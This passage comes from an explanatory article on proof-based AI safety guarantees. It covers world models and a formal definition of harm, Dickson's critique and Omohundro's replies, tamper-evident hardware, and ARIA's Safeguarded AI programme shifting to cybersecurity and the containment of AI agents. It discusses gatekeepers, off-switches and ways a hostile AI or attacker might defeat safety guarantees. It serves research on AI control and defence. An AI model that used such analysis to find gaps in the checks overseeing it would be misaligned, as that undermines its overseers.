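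This proof relies on the sensors detecting everyone and the brakes working as described. On ice, the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second and need 55 metres to stop.

The model is also too conservative for most streets, where somebody on the pavement is nearly always within 7.5 metres. A more practical model would assume that people on the pavement don't suddenly run into the road. That is usually true, but it is a claim about behavior, and the guarantee would hold only when that claim is true. For a self-driving car, the paper proposes a full set of rules for the situations the designers modelled and a smaller set of core safety rules for everything else.

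A chatbot has no comparable limits. If someone asks how much of a painkiller to take, the effect of the answer depends on their weight, what other medicines they take and whether they read the answer correctly. A world model that allowed every possible reaction would include a harmful reaction to almost any answer. Even a refusal might hurt someone who needed help. Excluding unlikely reactions would make a proof possible, but someone would have to justify the exclusions for every kind of user and question. Advice can also have effects years later, when a monitor can no longer intervene.

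Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm that gives every outcome a score from 0 to 1 and sets a default score for the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different event would have led to a better one. If the default is 0.7 and bad advice leaves someone at 0.4 who would otherwise have been at 0.7, the advice caused harm. If the default were 0.3, the same advice would count as harmless.

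The definition is exact, but someone still has to choose the scores and the default, and the world model has to predict what would have happened otherwise. The paper presents the definition as a starting point and calls applying it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Andrew Dickson's critique

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that neither this proposal nor Tegmark and Omohundro's would produce strong guarantees against the main threats from AI any time soon, and Omohundro replied at length.

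Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to prove things from. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain bugs in the code, but it could not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

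Omohundro answered that physicists do know the basic laws behind everything that happens at ordinary energies. Engineers use simpler models for bridges, engines and circuits instead of simulating every atom, and they know under what conditions each model works. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

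But bridge designers want their bridges to stand. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that someone who wanted a bridge to fall could probably find a design that follows every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, and wants more detailed models for that reason. The record of bridges is therefore good evidence for guarantees against accidents, but much weaker evidence for those against a hostile AI system.

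Even when the laws are known, their consequences may also be too hard to calculate. Dickson's example, like Hatfield-Dodds's, is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was at the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. Misinformation may be even harder to model, since nobody can know in advance who will read a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it.

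Omohundro had in mind a narrower theorem, about a signature check in a DNA synthesis machine. The machine would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from a government database or a review committee. This is stricter than a list of banned sequences, because the machine would also refuse a new virus that nobody had approved. The proof requires no biology because the committee handles that part, but it does not cover the committee's mistakes. Researchers would also have to wait for approval of every new sequence.

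This answer works for the DNA machine because refusing to make an unknown sequence is usually safe, and the machine can still make known ones. It is less helpful for a chatbot because a committee can't approve every response in advance.

### Missing data about the starting state

Even a perfect model of the human body would need data about a particular body to start from. Dickson notes that researchers at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 million gigabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that the laws of physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would estimate such facts from observations and allow for the uncertainty.

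Another participant argued that even with known laws, nobody can usefully predict complex systems far into the future. Omohundro replied that simulating a system is only one way to prove things about it, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If friction is negligible, its total energy never changes:

```
E  =  (1/2) × m × v²  +  (1/2) × k × x²
```

Here m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position. The term with v is never negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting position. This bound also helps when data is missing, because it doesn't depend on knowing exactly where the weight started or how fast it was moving.

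Energy is an invariant here, like the range of frequencies in the grid example. The method works wherever someone can find an invariant. One participant in the discussion doubted that one exists for complex systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behavior of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but said that people can constrain these systems and prove that they stay within the constraints.

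Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue, among other things, that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work, and that this would require the world to be predictable enough for people to build good models too. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs only one working plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the attacker might try. The attacker's predictions could also come from a neural network that nobody can read.

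Their other, more convincing argument is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. For example, if a self-driving car completes a million test miles without an accident, its developers can conclude that accidents are rare only by assuming that future roads will resemble the test roads. That assumption could fail if other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to self-driving cars. Even a model too rough to support a strong guarantee gives critics a specific assumption to dispute.

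### How much AI can help with the models

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs but not to help model the world, at least until it far surpassed human experts. By then, the guarantees would come too late. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without producing the necessary models, so adding many AIs with the ability of human experts might not be enough.

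Omohundro cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and expected this to lead to rapid progress on safety. AI has more than met that forecast, as the proofs about libsignal show. But those proofs concern software, and Dickson had already granted that AI would help with that part of the work. They don't show whether AI can produce trustworthy models of cells or societies.

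Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as readable programs that include probabilities. People could then inspect the assumptions and test the programs against data. They expect accurate prediction to be one of the main difficulties, and they warn that a model of human behavior may have to be either less accurate or less readable.

### Matching a proof to a machine

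Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine, someone still has to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or faulty part. This is harder with a chatbot, because users can't see which program is answering them. Dickson concluded that such proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

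Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering. The device holds a secret key and erases it if anyone opens the case. If the device can still sign a message with that key, its owner has some assurance that nobody has interfered with it. The owner must still trust the tamper sensors and the factory, so Omohundro also wants reliable records of how every component was made and maintained.

Such hardware could also enforce agreements. In a discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post he wrote with Ben Goldhaber, Omohundro writes that fairly simple provable hardware could impose joint limits on several parties. For instance, two AI companies might agree to cap the computing power they use, with chips that stop at the limit.

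Dickson and some of the people who replied also disagreed about how strong a guarantee has to be. One of them pointed out that the 2024 proposal allows a bound on the probability of failure instead of certainty. Dickson answered that even a 1% chance of making a dangerous virus would be far too high. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%. A bound of one in a billion would be much more useful, but it would require a correspondingly reliable world model.

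Dalrymple and colleagues recommend combining these guarantees with other layers of protection, including ordinary testing. They expect partial successes, such as secure logins and remote off-switches, to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. The Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda from 2025, also takes a layered approach, combining work on building trustworthy systems with risk assessment and post-release monitoring.

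### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, designed the programme and was its first director. It started in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* had three parts, according to its archived funding calls. The first was a set of tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. In the second, a nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. In the third, teams would apply the results to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. An AI system's output would have to pass through a "gatekeeper" that required a verified guarantee. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would help persuade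 the world to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the capabilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the money to the tools and broadened them to cover software and hardware as well as physical control systems.

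Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the tools was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires, which exposes them to attack. A verified firewall would protect the grid without requiring a proof about electricity or the behavior of the grid's customers.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for projects that control physical systems and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the rapid progress of AI as the reason. ARIA had worked on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and concluded that this was wrong. The programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. A gatekeeper offers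 little protection from people who can use equally powerful AI without one, so making likely targets harder to attack became more urgent.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the programme's current funding call, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team of attackers tests what they build.

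The existing projects on physical systems were allowed to finish. One team, SAILS, studies the supply of medicines. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. It is still working with companies to build and test products, so these results are a basis for future guarantees but are not yet evidence that such guarantees work in practice.

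ARIA created its programme partly to demonstrate safety guarantees in the physical world, but it now plans to demonstrate the programme's tools mainly on software and hardware, where people already know how to write useful specifications. It attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the faster feedback that software provides, not to a finding that proofs about the physical world are impossible.

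The tools are still meant to handle physical systems eventually. Ammann wants them to support certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. In the grid example, the range from −0.25 to 0.25 is a certificate, because anyone can confirm with one line of arithmetic that the frequency never leaves it. For a real grid controlled by a neural network, AI would search for a far more complicated certificate, and a small, trusted program would check it.

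The revised plan is more modest for climate, epidemics and the economy, where Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof might then show that the parts of an epidemic model are consistent with each other, but not that the epidemic will follow the model.

The plan also lists several of Dickson's concerns as open problems. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them, and people affected by an AI system need a fair way to decide which risks are acceptable. Ammann hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but as of May 2026 had not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027.
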